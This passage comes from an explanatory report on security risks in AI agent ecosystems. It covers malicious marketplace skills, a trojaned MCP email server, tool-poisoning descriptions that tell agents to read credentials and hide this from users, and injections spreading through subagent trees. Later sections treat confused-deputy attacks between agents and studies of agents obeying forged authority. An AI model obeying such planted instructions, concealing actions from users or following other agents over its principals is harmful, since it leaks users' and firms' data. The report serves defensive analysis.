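| ClawHub, early February 2026 (Koi) | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| ClawHub, 16 February 2026 (Koi) | 824 | over 10,700 | just under 8% |
| ClawHub (Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues) | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Two other registries, January 2026 (Liu and colleagues) | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |

By 5 February, the security firm Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to the ClawHavoc campaign, more than Koi's total eleven days later. The firms probably used different criteria. Liu and colleagues set a strict standard, counting a skill only if they observed it behaving maliciously.

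A few publishers also uploaded most of the malicious skills in these counts. Antiy traced its 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 81% came from two accounts. Liu and colleagues attribute 54% of their cases to one actor. One person with an upload script can therefore double the malicious share of a marketplace in a day without doubling anyone's chance of installing a malicious skill, and none of these figures measures the number of victims.

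After the first reports, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus programs, and with a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May 2026. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as before to lead users to password stealers. Another contained 22 megabytes of padding, which put it over the size limit of many scanners. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

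By June the marketplace had 65,175 skills, and 78% had no stars or comments from users. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the marketplace's three scanners and found that they disagreed on 38% of the skills all three had checked. Two human reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought a person should look at, a category broader than malware. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace, but they suggest that a "pass" from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

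### The email tool that copied every message

Agents can also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from programs called *MCP servers*. In September 2025 Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The email delivery company Postmark had published a server on GitHub that let AI assistants send email. A developer unconnected with the company copied it and uploaded it to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. He then added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address he controlled.

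The model asked the tool to send an email to the right person, and the tool did so. The model did nothing wrong, and there was no prompt injection. The server sent the extra copy over its own connection to the email service. Software that inspects the traffic between an agent and its tools would have detected nothing unusual, as the developer of one such program acknowledges in Herkos' *The malicious server*. Asking the user to approve each email would not have helped either, because the request the user saw would have been correct.

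Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker, but it presents these figures as guesses. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20% were in active use, counted each of those as one organisation, and assumed each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. As with Cline, nobody knows how many led to a working installation.

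The developer uploaded the package on 15 September and added the malicious line on the 17th, so the clean versions covered about two days. This weakens Koi's description of the case as a betrayal of trust after 15 versions that worked perfectly. The developer removed the package from npm about eight days after adding the line, after Koi had contacted him. That stopped new downloads, but copies already on people's machines would have gone on forwarding mail until someone uninstalled them.

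### Tool descriptions that redirect an agent

Postmark-mcp contained a malicious line of code, which a careful reviewer could have found. A tool server can also steal data when its code is harmless. Whoever runs the server writes the tool descriptions that go into the model's input. If a description contains an instruction, the model may follow it, as Anna's assistant followed the attacker's email. Unlike an email, which the agent has to receive and open, a tool description is in the input from the start of every session.

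Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) was an early demonstration of this attack, which the firm named *tool poisoning*. Its researchers built a tool that added two numbers and accepted a text note along with them. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to read files containing the user's credentials, pass the contents as the note, and not tell the user. They then connected the tool to Cursor, a coding agent, and asked for a simple sum. The agent read the files and sent their contents to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full note, so the user could not see the stolen key.

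In a second experiment, the researchers connected the malicious adding tool alongside a trustworthy email tool. The adding tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent then used the email tool to send mail to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not need to use the adding tool, so a user who checked the log of tools used would have found only the email tool, though its recorded inputs would have shown the wrong address.

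A server's owner can also change the description after the user has approved it. Microsoft (2026) illustrates this with a finance department:

1. A team builds an agent to answer questions about suppliers' invoices. It connects the agent to a list of approved suppliers, to email, and to an outside service that checks bank details. The responsible manager approves the service, but nobody does a separate security review.
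2. Someone updates the service's tool description. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the new text asks for a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices with every request, supposedly to help detect fraud.
3. The agent's software picks up the new description automatically and does not ask for fresh approval.
4. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, which the analyst has permission to see, and sends them to the service along with the question.
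5. The service returns a believable answer and passes the invoices to the attacker.

The agent has permission to take every action in this example. Microsoft reports that attackers used the technique on a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it names no victims and gives no figures.

*MCPTox* (2025) used tools from more than 45 real MCP servers to measure how often poisoned tool descriptions mislead models. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. Some models did much better than others, and all of them are now old, so the average is weak evidence about current products. *MCPTox* also tried moving attack text written for ordinary prompt injection into tool descriptions. It concluded that such text may be too weak there, where it is one description among many, so an attacker probably has to write text specifically for tool descriptions.

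*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign in August 2026 to add a server with changing tool descriptions to real software projects. The server offered to format and summarise text, and its descriptions were harmless for the first three tool calls. A reviewer who tried the tool once or twice would have seen nothing wrong. After the third call, the descriptions instructed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user. One GitHub account proposed adding the server, or a related file or listing, to 23 projects within 74 minutes. When Fogel's firm, Pillar Security, reviewed the proposals, 19 were closed, four were still open and none had been merged. This is good evidence that someone tried the method, but there is no known theft.

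Skills can also steer an agent through instructions alone, as two of the five that Unit 42 found did. One posed as a financial adviser for users in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question about money, and to always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill. The other had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to push up the price of a token. Neither was built to steal data, but a skill that can control which links an agent recommends could presumably also control which files it sends.

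Attacks of this kind seem to be rare so far. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 86% relied on a fake prerequisite, and hardly any used prompt injection. One reason may be that malicious code is more reliable. When the researchers generated their own malicious skills and ran them in an isolated environment, 94.5% of those with malicious code worked, compared with 75.8% of those with malicious instructions. Some attacks may also be missed, because scanners are worse at finding malicious instructions. The best specialised detector caught 98.4% of the skills with malicious code but a much smaller share of those with malicious instructions.

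### Agents that employees install themselves

An employee who installs an unapproved agent usually wants to get work done faster. The agent runs with the employee's access, which may be more than the employee has thought about. That access can include internal code, customer databases, and logged-in browser sessions.

Personal accounts add to the problem. Anna's colleague might pay for his own subscription to an agent and point it at a folder of spreadsheets. The agent cannot log in to the firm's systems through that subscription, but it can read whatever he has saved on his laptop, including a price list he downloaded last month. The framework sends the contents to the model's maker under his own agreement with that company, which his employer has never seen. The employer's logs record that he downloaded the price list, but nothing after that. If he leaves, he keeps the account and its stored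 conversations.

Such an agent can then bring in others. If the colleague had installed OpenClaw and added a skill from the ClawHub marketplace, he would have exposed his employer to the marketplace's malware without the firm knowing that anyone there used it.

It is hard to find out how common this is. In *Shadow AI Agents*, Borah (2026) reports that 79% of organisations lack visibility into the AI agents and connected tools in their systems, and that 47% of AI use in companies goes through personal accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, republished the article, but Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for AI agents. He credits the first figure to unnamed "recent enterprise research", cites no source for the second, and gives no sample size or question wording for either. The 47% also covers all use of AI, not just agents, so it would include someone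 who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph.

*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), published in the technology magazine TechRadar in September 2026, reported that the rogue agents had affected the firms' business or their customers. "Gone rogue" could describe an agent that quoted a customer the wrong price as well as one that leaked the firm's payroll. The headline figure therefore doesn't separate data theft from ordinary mistakes, or unapproved agents from approved ones.

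Managers can't count agents they don't know about, and better sampling would not remove this main difficulty. They can say whether they suspect that such agents exist, but their suspicions may be too high or too low. Asking about "visibility" doesn't solve the problem, because a firm with no unapproved agents and no monitoring would give the same answer as a firm with hundreds. Most of the companies that pay for these surveys also sell tools for finding or controlling agents. This gives them a reason to ask broad questions and publish the most worrying answer, though it doesn't make their numbers false.

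Direct counts, such as Glow's tally of leaked screenshots, are more useful because they don't depend on anyone's suspicions. Glow's tally still can't show what proportion of firms have unapproved agents, because it includes only organisations whose images had already leaked. To estimate that proportion, researchers would have to search the computers and network traffic of a random sample of firms and compare the agents they found with those each firm had approved.

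## What an agent passes on to the agents it creates

Some agents are on a computer because another agent created them there. *Spawning* means creating and starting a subagent during a task. The parent's model writes a task and requests a new agent, and the framework starts the agent.

A subagent receives some of its parent's authority, some or all of the parent's memory, and instructions the parent wrote. The framework passes these on when it creates the subagent, so they reflect the parent's state at that moment and can go out of date while the subagent works. Each of these can help an attacker who has compromised one agent gain control of several.

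### What a subagent receives

An agent's authority consists of its tools, permissions and credentials. In Claude Code, a subagent gets nearly all the main conversation's tools unless someone has specified a shorter list, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. If the user has told the main agent to skip permission prompts, its subagents skip them too, and their own settings can't override this. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that subagents inherit their parent's permissions. They also found that access checks are built into individual tools, so a change that the file tool blocks can still be made through the command line. Removing a subagent's editing tool therefore does little to prevent it from changing files if it still has the command line.

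Credentials can be even harder to withhold. In OpenClaw, every agent can use a shared credential store when its own store lacks the credential it needs. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* confirms that no setting blocks an agent's access to the shared store.

Some frameworks give a new agent less authority than its parent. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined OpenCode, another coding agent, and found that a subagent loses its parent's to-do list and, by default, the ability to create further subagents. A subagent of the standard "build" agent can still edit files and run commands. Restricting spawning therefore limits how many agents an attacker can reach that way, but does little to limit the damage each one can do.

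Inherited authority determines what a subagent can steal if it is compromised, but does not by itself compromise the subagent. For example, if Anna's orchestrator creates a subagent to sort invoices, and the subagent inherits access to her mailbox and the right to send mail, a compromised subagent can read her mail and send it out without help from another agent.

An agent can pass all, part or none of its memory to a subagent. OpenClaw calls a full copy of the parent's conversation a *fork*. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, ordinary subagents start with a clean conversation, but a subagent with its own thread in a chat app starts as a fork by default. Claude Code also starts most subagents with a clean conversation and offers forks as an option.

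A subagent that starts fresh can still inherit memory. Most Claude Code subagents load the same standing memory files as the main agent, so hostile text in one of those files would reach them too. OpenClaw passes on less. An earlier version of its *Sub-agents* documentation lists only two files for a clean subagent, one with working instructions and one about tools, and excludes the long-term memory file.

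The parent's model also writes the subagent's instructions, even when the user has chosen the subagent by name. In Claude Code, the user's message goes to the main agent, which writes the subagent's task. A hostile email in the main agent's input can influence every task the agent writes from then on. A parent can therefore compromise a subagent even if the subagent has inherited none of its memory.

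Some of the rules a subagent receives can soon be out of date. In OpenClaw, an agent's owner can set which tools the agent may use depending on who sent it a message. A subagent keeps the rule that applied when its parent created it, even if the owner later tightens that rule. This problem is limited, because a new message from outside makes the framework look up the current rule, and several other restrictions always apply in their latest form. But a subagent that works for an hour without a new message can follow the outdated rule for the whole hour.

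### A model of the agent tree

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models spawning mathematically as a tree with the main agent, a₀, at its root. Every other agent has exactly one parent, and an agent's descendants are its children, their children and so on.

Each agent a has a memory m(a) and a set of capabilities, such as the right to create or stop other agents. Each subagent b also has a role, ρ(b), such as searching or checking, and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of tools and services that the role permits. The model has three inheritance modes for memory:

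- *Inherit-full*: the subagent receives everything in the parent's memory.
- *Inherit-partial*: the subagent receives a selection that the parent makes.
- *Agent-agnostic*: the subagent receives none of the parent's memory.

Cai and colleagues then set out three *invariants*, conditions that a secure system must never break. For a subagent b with parent a, they are:

- **Memory isolation.** Under inherit-full, m(b) ⊆ m(a), meaning that b's memory contains nothing that isn't in a's. Under inherit-partial, m(b) ⊆ σ(a,b), where σ(a,b) is the parent's selection. Under agent-agnostic, m(b) is empty.
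- **Resource access.** Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), meaning that b can use only the tools and services permitted for its role.
- **Termination.** An agent may stop b only if it has the right to stop agents and is either b's parent or the root.

For Anna's invoice subagent, the memory condition could let it receive the invoices but not the rest of the morning's mail. The resource condition would deny it access to the mail server if sorting invoices doesn't require email. The termination condition would prevent it from stopping another subagent that checks outgoing messages.

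The memory condition makes sense only for the memory a subagent starts with, since any subagent collects new text as it works. Meeting the condition also does not guarantee safety, because if a system's designers choose inherit-full, a subagent that receives all of its parent's memory meets it even when that memory contains an attacker's instructions. Checking the invariants can reveal that a system shares more than its designers intended, but not that the design itself allows too much sharing.

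### How one injection reaches every descendant

Let ε be hostile text in the root agent's memory, so ε ∈ m(a₀). Suppose the framework copies the parent's full memory at every spawn, so m(b) = m(a) when a creates b.

1. The root creates a subagent b₁. Since m(b₁) = m(a₀), the hostile text is in m(b₁).
2. b₁ creates a subagent b₂. Since m(b₂) = m(b₁), the text is in m(b₂) as well.
3. A chain of such creations connects the root to each of its descendants, so repeating the step carries the text to all of them.

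Cai and colleagues call this *transitive contamination*. The attacker has to get the text into only one agent, because the framework then copies it from agent to agent, whether or not any of them obeys it. A contaminated agent becomes compromised only if it acts on the text.

A subagent created before the hostile text arrived has a copy without that text, and so do any agents it creates, unless the text reaches them by another route.

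The tree of subagents can in principle be large. OpenClaw's current defaults allow five levels of subagents and five active children per agent, for a maximum of 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents. Summarising Anna's mail would never need that many, and only eight can run at once by default. The earlier documentation gives a default of one level, for a maximum of five subagents. Claude Code also allows five levels, but a fork cannot create another fork, so full copies cannot be passed from fork to fork.

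Cai and colleagues acknowledge that copying all of the parent's memory is the worst case. They distinguish subagents that hold a continuing conversation from those that do a single job and report back. The second kind becomes contaminated only if its starting prompt includes the hostile part of the parent's memory.

The researchers write that a subagent spawned in OpenClaw receives its parent's complete state, including the chat history. According to the current documentation, this is the default only for subagents with their own chat threads. The difference may be because the researchers ran their experiments through Discord, a chat service in which OpenClaw supports such threads. An OpenClaw user whose agent creates only subagents without their own threads is less exposed than the general result suggests.

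### Why cleaning the parent is not enough

Suppose Anna's orchestrator reads the attacker's email at 9:00. At 9:05 it creates a subagent with a full copy of its memory to go through the year's invoices. At 9:10 an administrator notices the email and deletes it from the orchestrator's memory. The subagent's copy still contains the email, and the subagent may act on it.

Agent b received a copy of m(a) at time t₀. Removing ε from m(a) at a later time t₁ does not change m(b), because the two memories are not linked after the copy. Useful corrections made after the copy do not reach b either. If Anna tells the orchestrator at 9:10 to send nothing outside the firm, the subagent continues without that rule. Copying less memory would reduce the chance of passing on hostile text, but cleaning the orchestrator's memory would still not remove any hostile text the subagent had already inherited.

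Hostile text can also remain in the transcripts of finished subagents. Claude Code stores these transcripts separately from the main conversation and deletes them after 30 days by default. The main agent can resume most kinds of finished subagent, with their full history, by sending them a message. Someone who removes a hostile email from the main conversation would therefore have to check the old subagents' transcripts too. A subagent whose history contains the email could also bring its text back into the main agent's input through a report.

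Shutting down the parent may not solve the problem either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that continue to run "invisibly and ungoverned" after someone terminates the agent that launched them. OpenClaw tries to prevent this by stopping an agent's descendants along with the agent. A full reset of a conversation also cancels its unfinished subagents before clearing the text. If the cancellation is incomplete, the reset fails with an error and leaves the conversation unchanged. For Anna's administrator, a reset would be safer than deleting a single email.

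Cai and colleagues propose a shared log in which the parent records when it changes or withdraws part of its memory. Each subagent would check the log before acting on anything it had inherited. This would help only after somebody had identified the hostile text, and a model influenced by that text might ignore the result of the check. For shared files, the researchers suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself makes the check and rejects any action based on outdated information.

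### The demonstrations on OpenClaw

The researchers tested OpenClaw in an isolated environment with mostly default settings, but with the command line enabled. They demonstrated a separate weakness in each of four experiments.

To test whether a subagent inherits memory from the agent that creates it, researchers gave the main agent a rule to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. After changing the file, they sent the subagent a message containing the word. The subagent reported the new contents, although nobody had given it the rule directly.

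Cai and colleagues conclude that the inheritance is "live". The new contents show that the subagent opened the file itself, but it could have received the rule as an ordinary copy when it was created. A live link between the two memories would also contradict their argument that a subagent keeps hostile text after the parent has lost it.

To test authority, researchers created a subagent with an opening task that had nothing to do with running programs. They then told it to run a program disguised as a music file and to set the program to start at every login. The subagent did both, and the framework neither blocked it nor requested confirmation. The program ran again after a restart.

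In the experiment on outdated state, the main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded the result. A subagent meanwhile changed the file to "COMPROMISED". The main agent did not learn of the change, so its record still read "VERIFIED_SAFE". The same kind of error can occur in ordinary software when two programs share a file. The experiment shows that the agents' views can diverge, but the researchers did not test a subagent whose parent had been cleaned. The evidence for that case is the derivation and how frameworks store conversations.

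In the last experiment, two subagents of the same parent reported the price of bitcoin. The researchers told one to stop the other, and it did, which broke the termination invariant. An attacker could use the same weakness to stop a subagent that monitors outgoing data. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, an agent can cancel work only within its own part of the tree, so the developers may have since fixed this.

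Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. They reproduced the core behaviour with all five and concluded that changing the model offers "no meaningful security improvement". This is convincing for the copying, because the framework copies memory whichever model it runs, but less so for what happens afterwards, because a model still has to act on the copied text. Ye and colleagues found in their tests of a hidden command that models can differ greatly in this respect.

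The study also covers two other open-source frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, which create only single-job subagents. These start from a prompt written for their role instead of a copy of the parent's memory, so hostile text spreads only if the parent includes it in the prompt. The attack in which one subagent stops another does not apply, because it needs a subagent that holds a continuing conversation.

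Agent Zero and Hermes still have some of the same weaknesses. Corrections do not reach subagents that are already running, and neither framework strictly limits a subagent to the tools its role needs. In Hermes, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation but inherits access to tools, according to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*. Hermes does ask the user to confirm some critical commands, which makes attacks harder but relies on the user to recognise a bad request. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to features the frameworks lack, such as continuing conversations, so adding these later could bring the problems back.

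These experiments are good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but the researchers report no success rates, so it is unclear whether an attack worked every time or once in ten attempts. They also assume that the attacker has already compromised one agent. In the "popcorn" test, they typed the rule into the main agent themselves, and a model has more reason to follow its user's rule than a command in a stranger's email. No real data left the test environment.

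The proposed defences are similarly untested. Besides the shared log, they include a register of what each subagent may do and a filter on the memory it inherits. Cai and colleagues explain how a defence would have stopped the attack in each experiment, but they give no measurements from a working version. The filter also needs an accurate label on every piece of the parent's memory, a problem they leave for future work. An attacker's note in an invoice could easily get the same label as the invoice, and the filter would then pass both to the subagent that sorts invoices.

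### How a stranger's request becomes a task

A full copy of the parent's conversation at least preserves the attacker's email as an email. That information can disappear when the parent writes a task in its own words. Suppose Anna's orchestrator creates its sender only when it needs one:

1. The framework adds the attacker's email to the orchestrator's input and tags it as a tool result.
2. The orchestrator's model writes a task for a new subagent, asking it to send the latest supplier contract to the outside address "as requested".
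3. The framework gives the subagent this task as its assignment. The original email is not in the subagent's input.

The subagent cannot tell from the task that the request came from a stranger. A filter that searches for the attacker's wording may miss the request because the orchestrator has rewritten it in ordinary business language. Training a model to ignore commands in tool results does not help much either, because the subagent receives the request as a task from its parent, which it is supposed to follow.

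*Provenance* is the record of where an instruction or a piece of data came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the removal of this record *provenance loss*. The content may survive, but a later agent can no longer tell whether it is reading outside data, a user's preference, a model's guess or an authorised rule. The survey calls it *laundering* when the text then appears to have more authority than its source justifies. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in six coding-agent frameworks that delegated text can lose the record of its origin and be mistaken for the user's own wish.

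*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that summarises the user's request and gives a subagent only part of it. The subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so even a valid credential does not show that anyone authorised the action. A further subagent adds another summary, which may lose more of the original request. Attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may shrink but never grow, would limit the damage but would not show who asked for the action.

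In Anthropic's Claude Code, a subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal directions for its task. But no message from another agent counts as the user's answer to a permission prompt or can change the subagent's permission settings. This protection works only for actions that trigger a prompt. If the subagent already has permission to send email, it can send a contract to an outsider without the user being asked.

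Protecting a parent agent from its subagents is easier than protecting subagents from their parent. OpenClaw treats a subagent's report as evidence, not as an instruction. Claude Code scans these reports for text that imitates its own system messages and marks what it finds. Neither approach is easy to apply to the tasks a parent assigns, because a subagent that treated its task only as evidence would not do any work.

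Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how often provenance disappears when a subagent reports to its parent. They asked Claude Code 180 questions about a collection of files containing genuine and forged records. The forgeries lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The orchestrator ran on Claude Opus 5 and its subagents on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

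When the orchestrator read the files itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 trials and accepted the false claim once. When a subagent read and summarized the files instead, only 96 of the 180 summaries included that warning, and the orchestrator accepted the false claim 75 times. When the subagents were as strong as the orchestrator, the orchestrator never accepted the false claim.

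Losing the warning probably contributed to the orchestrator's errors. The orchestrator accepted the false claim in 54 of the 84 trials where the summary omitted the warning (64%), and in 21 of the 96 where the summary included it (22%). But the researchers did not control what the subagents left out, so harder questions might have caused both the omissions and the errors. With a different kind of forgery, subagents dropped the warning even more often, but the omission did not predict errors.

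The experiment is indirect evidence about the theft from Anna because it concerns false facts rather than stolen data, and the information travels up the tree of agents rather than down. Also, wherever the researchers tried explicit instructions in place of forged records, the models resisted them. The experiment does show that a summary can remove the detail a capable model would have used to detect a deception.

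### Fifty contaminated subagents

Suppose an injection has reached 50 subagents, and each independently has a 2% chance of obeying it. The chance that all 50 ignore it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one obeys is about 64%. The same calculation applies to repeated hostile emails, but here the attacker needs to send only one injection because the framework repeats the attempt with each subagent.

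The assumption of independence is doubtful. The subagents often run the same model, and they have all received the same hostile text. If that text fails to influence one of them, it will probably fail with many of the others. An average of 2% can arise in different ways, with very different results:

| How the subagents behave | Chance that at least one of 50 obeys |
|---|---|
| All 50 react identically, and 2% of hostile texts work | 2% |
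| 10% of hostile texts can work, each with a 20% chance per subagent | about 10% |
| Each subagent reacts independently, with a 2% chance | about 64% |

The subagents are unlikely to all react identically, because a model's output can vary even when its input does not. In Wang and Mannby's tests, 13% of 3,652 pairs of repeated measurements on the same fact disagreed. They also compared the delegated system's failures with those of the weaker model working alone. With Codex, both failed on 20 of the same facts, compared with about 14 expected if their failures were independent. In two other comparisons, the overlap was not clearly different from chance. These results don't give a figure for 50 subagents with the same injection, but they suggest that neither extreme in the table is a safe assumption.

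Subagents can also influence one another, as agents did in the AISI tests, so one successful attempt could make others more likely. But if the first attempt sets off an alarm, someone could stop the rest in time. A subagent that routinely sends documents may also be more likely to obey a request to send one than a subagent that sorts invoices.

To steal the contract, a subagent that obeys the injection would also need access to the contract and a way to send it out. So even if the subagents react independently, 64% would be the chance of an attempted theft. How many of the 50 could complete it depends on the authority they inherited.

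## How one agent gets another to hand over data

An agent that lacks access to a contract can sometimes steal it through another agent that has access, even if neither agent created the other. A firm may run one agent that sorts support requests and another that maintains its records, and some products let such agents find each other and share work. The support agent can then pass an attacker's request to the records agent in an ordinary message, without copying over its memory, as can happen when an agent creates a subagent.

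### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer system. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

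A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that someone who lacks this authority induces to use it for them. The roles fit a pair of agents closely:

| Role | Hardy's case | Two agents in a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Party without the authority | The customer | An agent that can read incoming mail but not contracts |
| Deputy | The compiler | An agent that can open and send contracts |
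| Request | The name of a file | A message asking for a contract |
| Protected object | The billing file | The contract |
| Permission the system checks | The compiler's | The second agent's |

In both cases the request names an object but carries no permission to use it, and the system checks only whether the deputy has permission. The second agent may be able to identify exactly which contract it is sending, but it lacks reliable information about who wants the contract and whether that person may have it.

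Unlike Hardy's customer, the agent that makes the request has usually been tricked too, by an attacker's email or web page. Hardy's customer could misuse the compiler only through the one setting that accepted a file name, whereas an agent accepts almost any request that someone can put into words.

### The ServiceNow case

In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni described a test in which one AI agent recruited another to copy data. The test used Now Assist, which adds AI agents to the software ServiceNow sells to companies for handling support tickets and other internal requests. The researcher, Aaron Costello, put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records, including tickets. Costello also created a low-level account that could file tickets but not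 read anyone else's.

1. From the low-level account, the attacker files a ticket with hostile text in its description. The text asks for the contents of a second ticket, which the attacker cannot open, and suggests enlisting other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator asks the first agent to categorise the new ticket, and the agent reads the hostile text.
3. The first agent has no tool for changing records, so ServiceNow's software looks for an agent that does and finds the second one.
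4. The second agent reads the protected ticket and copies its contents into the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opens their own ticket and reads the stolen text.

The attacker received the data through their own ticket, so nothing had to leave the company's system. In other tests, Costello got agents to email the contents of records to an outside address and to give a user an administrator's role.

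By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the conversation. The system therefore checked whether the administrator could read the protected ticket, but not whether the person who wrote the hostile text could. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the test.

Three default settings let the first agent find the second:

- The language model behind the agents supported agent discovery. Customers could choose between two models, and both did.
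- Agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team, and agents on a team could call on each other.
- Every agent became discoverable when someone published it.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers can change those options, but Costello found that most users, and even administrators, don't know that the components behind agent discovery exist. Many customers have therefore probably never made a decision about them.

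The attack also needed tools that run without human approval. Costello recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and dividing agents into small teams so that a malicious ticket can reach fewer of them. He also recommends constant monitoring, which AppOmni sells. The attack does the most harm when an administrator triggers it. If a support worker with few permissions had opened the ticket, the agents could have copied only what that worker could read.

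### False claims of identity and rank

Many agents accept orders only from certain senders, so an attacker can gain by posing as one of them, though the hostile ticket did not have to. Microsoft lists this as inter-agent trust escalation when a compromised agent does it.

Suppose Anna's firm has an archive agent that releases contracts only to the finance director's assistant. A compromised agent sends it a message claiming to come from that assistant. The framework adds the message to the archive agent's input as text. If no software checks the sender, the model can identify it only from the wording. The 2026 review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* explains that messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic proof of origin, and that agents often infer identity from the conversation and role descriptions.

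Whether an agent falls for an impersonation can depend on what else is in its input. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test on Discord in which a person changed their display name to Chris, the name of an agent's owner. In a channel they had already used, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user number was not the owner's and refused. The person then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. It accepted the name and began to carry out privileged requests, such as shutting down. The impersonator in this test was a person, but an agent with its own chat account could presumably do the same.

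Asking a model to check an identity may not help. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) tested four commercial assistants and the open model Llama 3.2 by telling them that the user was their developer. All of them rejected the bare claim. But when the models were told to verify it by asking their own questions, a model could come to accept the claim even though the answers proved nothing. The paper distinguishes this from gaining new permissions. A mistaken model still can't open a file that its credentials don't cover, so the mistake matters only if the agent already has the authority the attacker wants.

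An instruction may not need to claim authority for an agent to obey it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) planted notices in agents' memory that claimed high authority and ordered the deletion of files. One such notice worked in 100% of trials with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the claim of authority, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62% respectively. But in a separate test, all ten models carried out a casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority. Across 50 wordings and 29 models, the average success rate was between 1.2% and 20%, depending on what counted as a deletion. An attacker with one well-chosen wording can therefore do far better than the average suggests. Rates were much lower when the system prompt explicitly prohibited deletion.

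Leong also tested software that admits only signed requests and limits what each one can do. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. Yet in 31 of 42 trials, an agent with a valid permit still brought about deletions that the permit technically allowed. Verifying identity can stop impostors, but a sender whose identity is genuine can still confuse a deputy.

False labels can influence newer models too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators that each had four subagents to consult, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. In many of the tests, the orchestrator saw a label for each subagent that gave, for example, the model it ran on or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The tests covered 16 combinations of model and framework, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and produced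 27,826 valid runs.

When the researchers swapped the family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer nearly three times as often. In runs where another subagent contradicted that answer, the orchestrator still acted on it 72% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 49% of the time in one framework and 55% in another. Such contradictions were uncommon, however. In 760 runs, under 3% of the total, the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. The experiment is good evidence that orchestrators handle conflicting reports badly, but not that most attacks of this kind succeed.

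An agent can also earn trust by behaving well. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often models checked a partner's work over a series of games. The four most capable models reduced their checks by about 60% to 85% when the partner was always reliable. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checks from 1.94 per game to 1.15, but made 2.32 per game if the partner had failed once early on. If agents in workplaces behave the same way, an attacker who compromises an agent with a long clean record will face less scrutiny than one who adds a new agent.

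### Whether models obey other agents more readily

The best-known evidence that models obey malicious requests from other agents comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models would install malware on a test machine. The malicious command arrived in a user's message, in a document that the agent retrieved, or in a request from another agent that had read the document.

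| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| User's message | 17 of 18 |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 |

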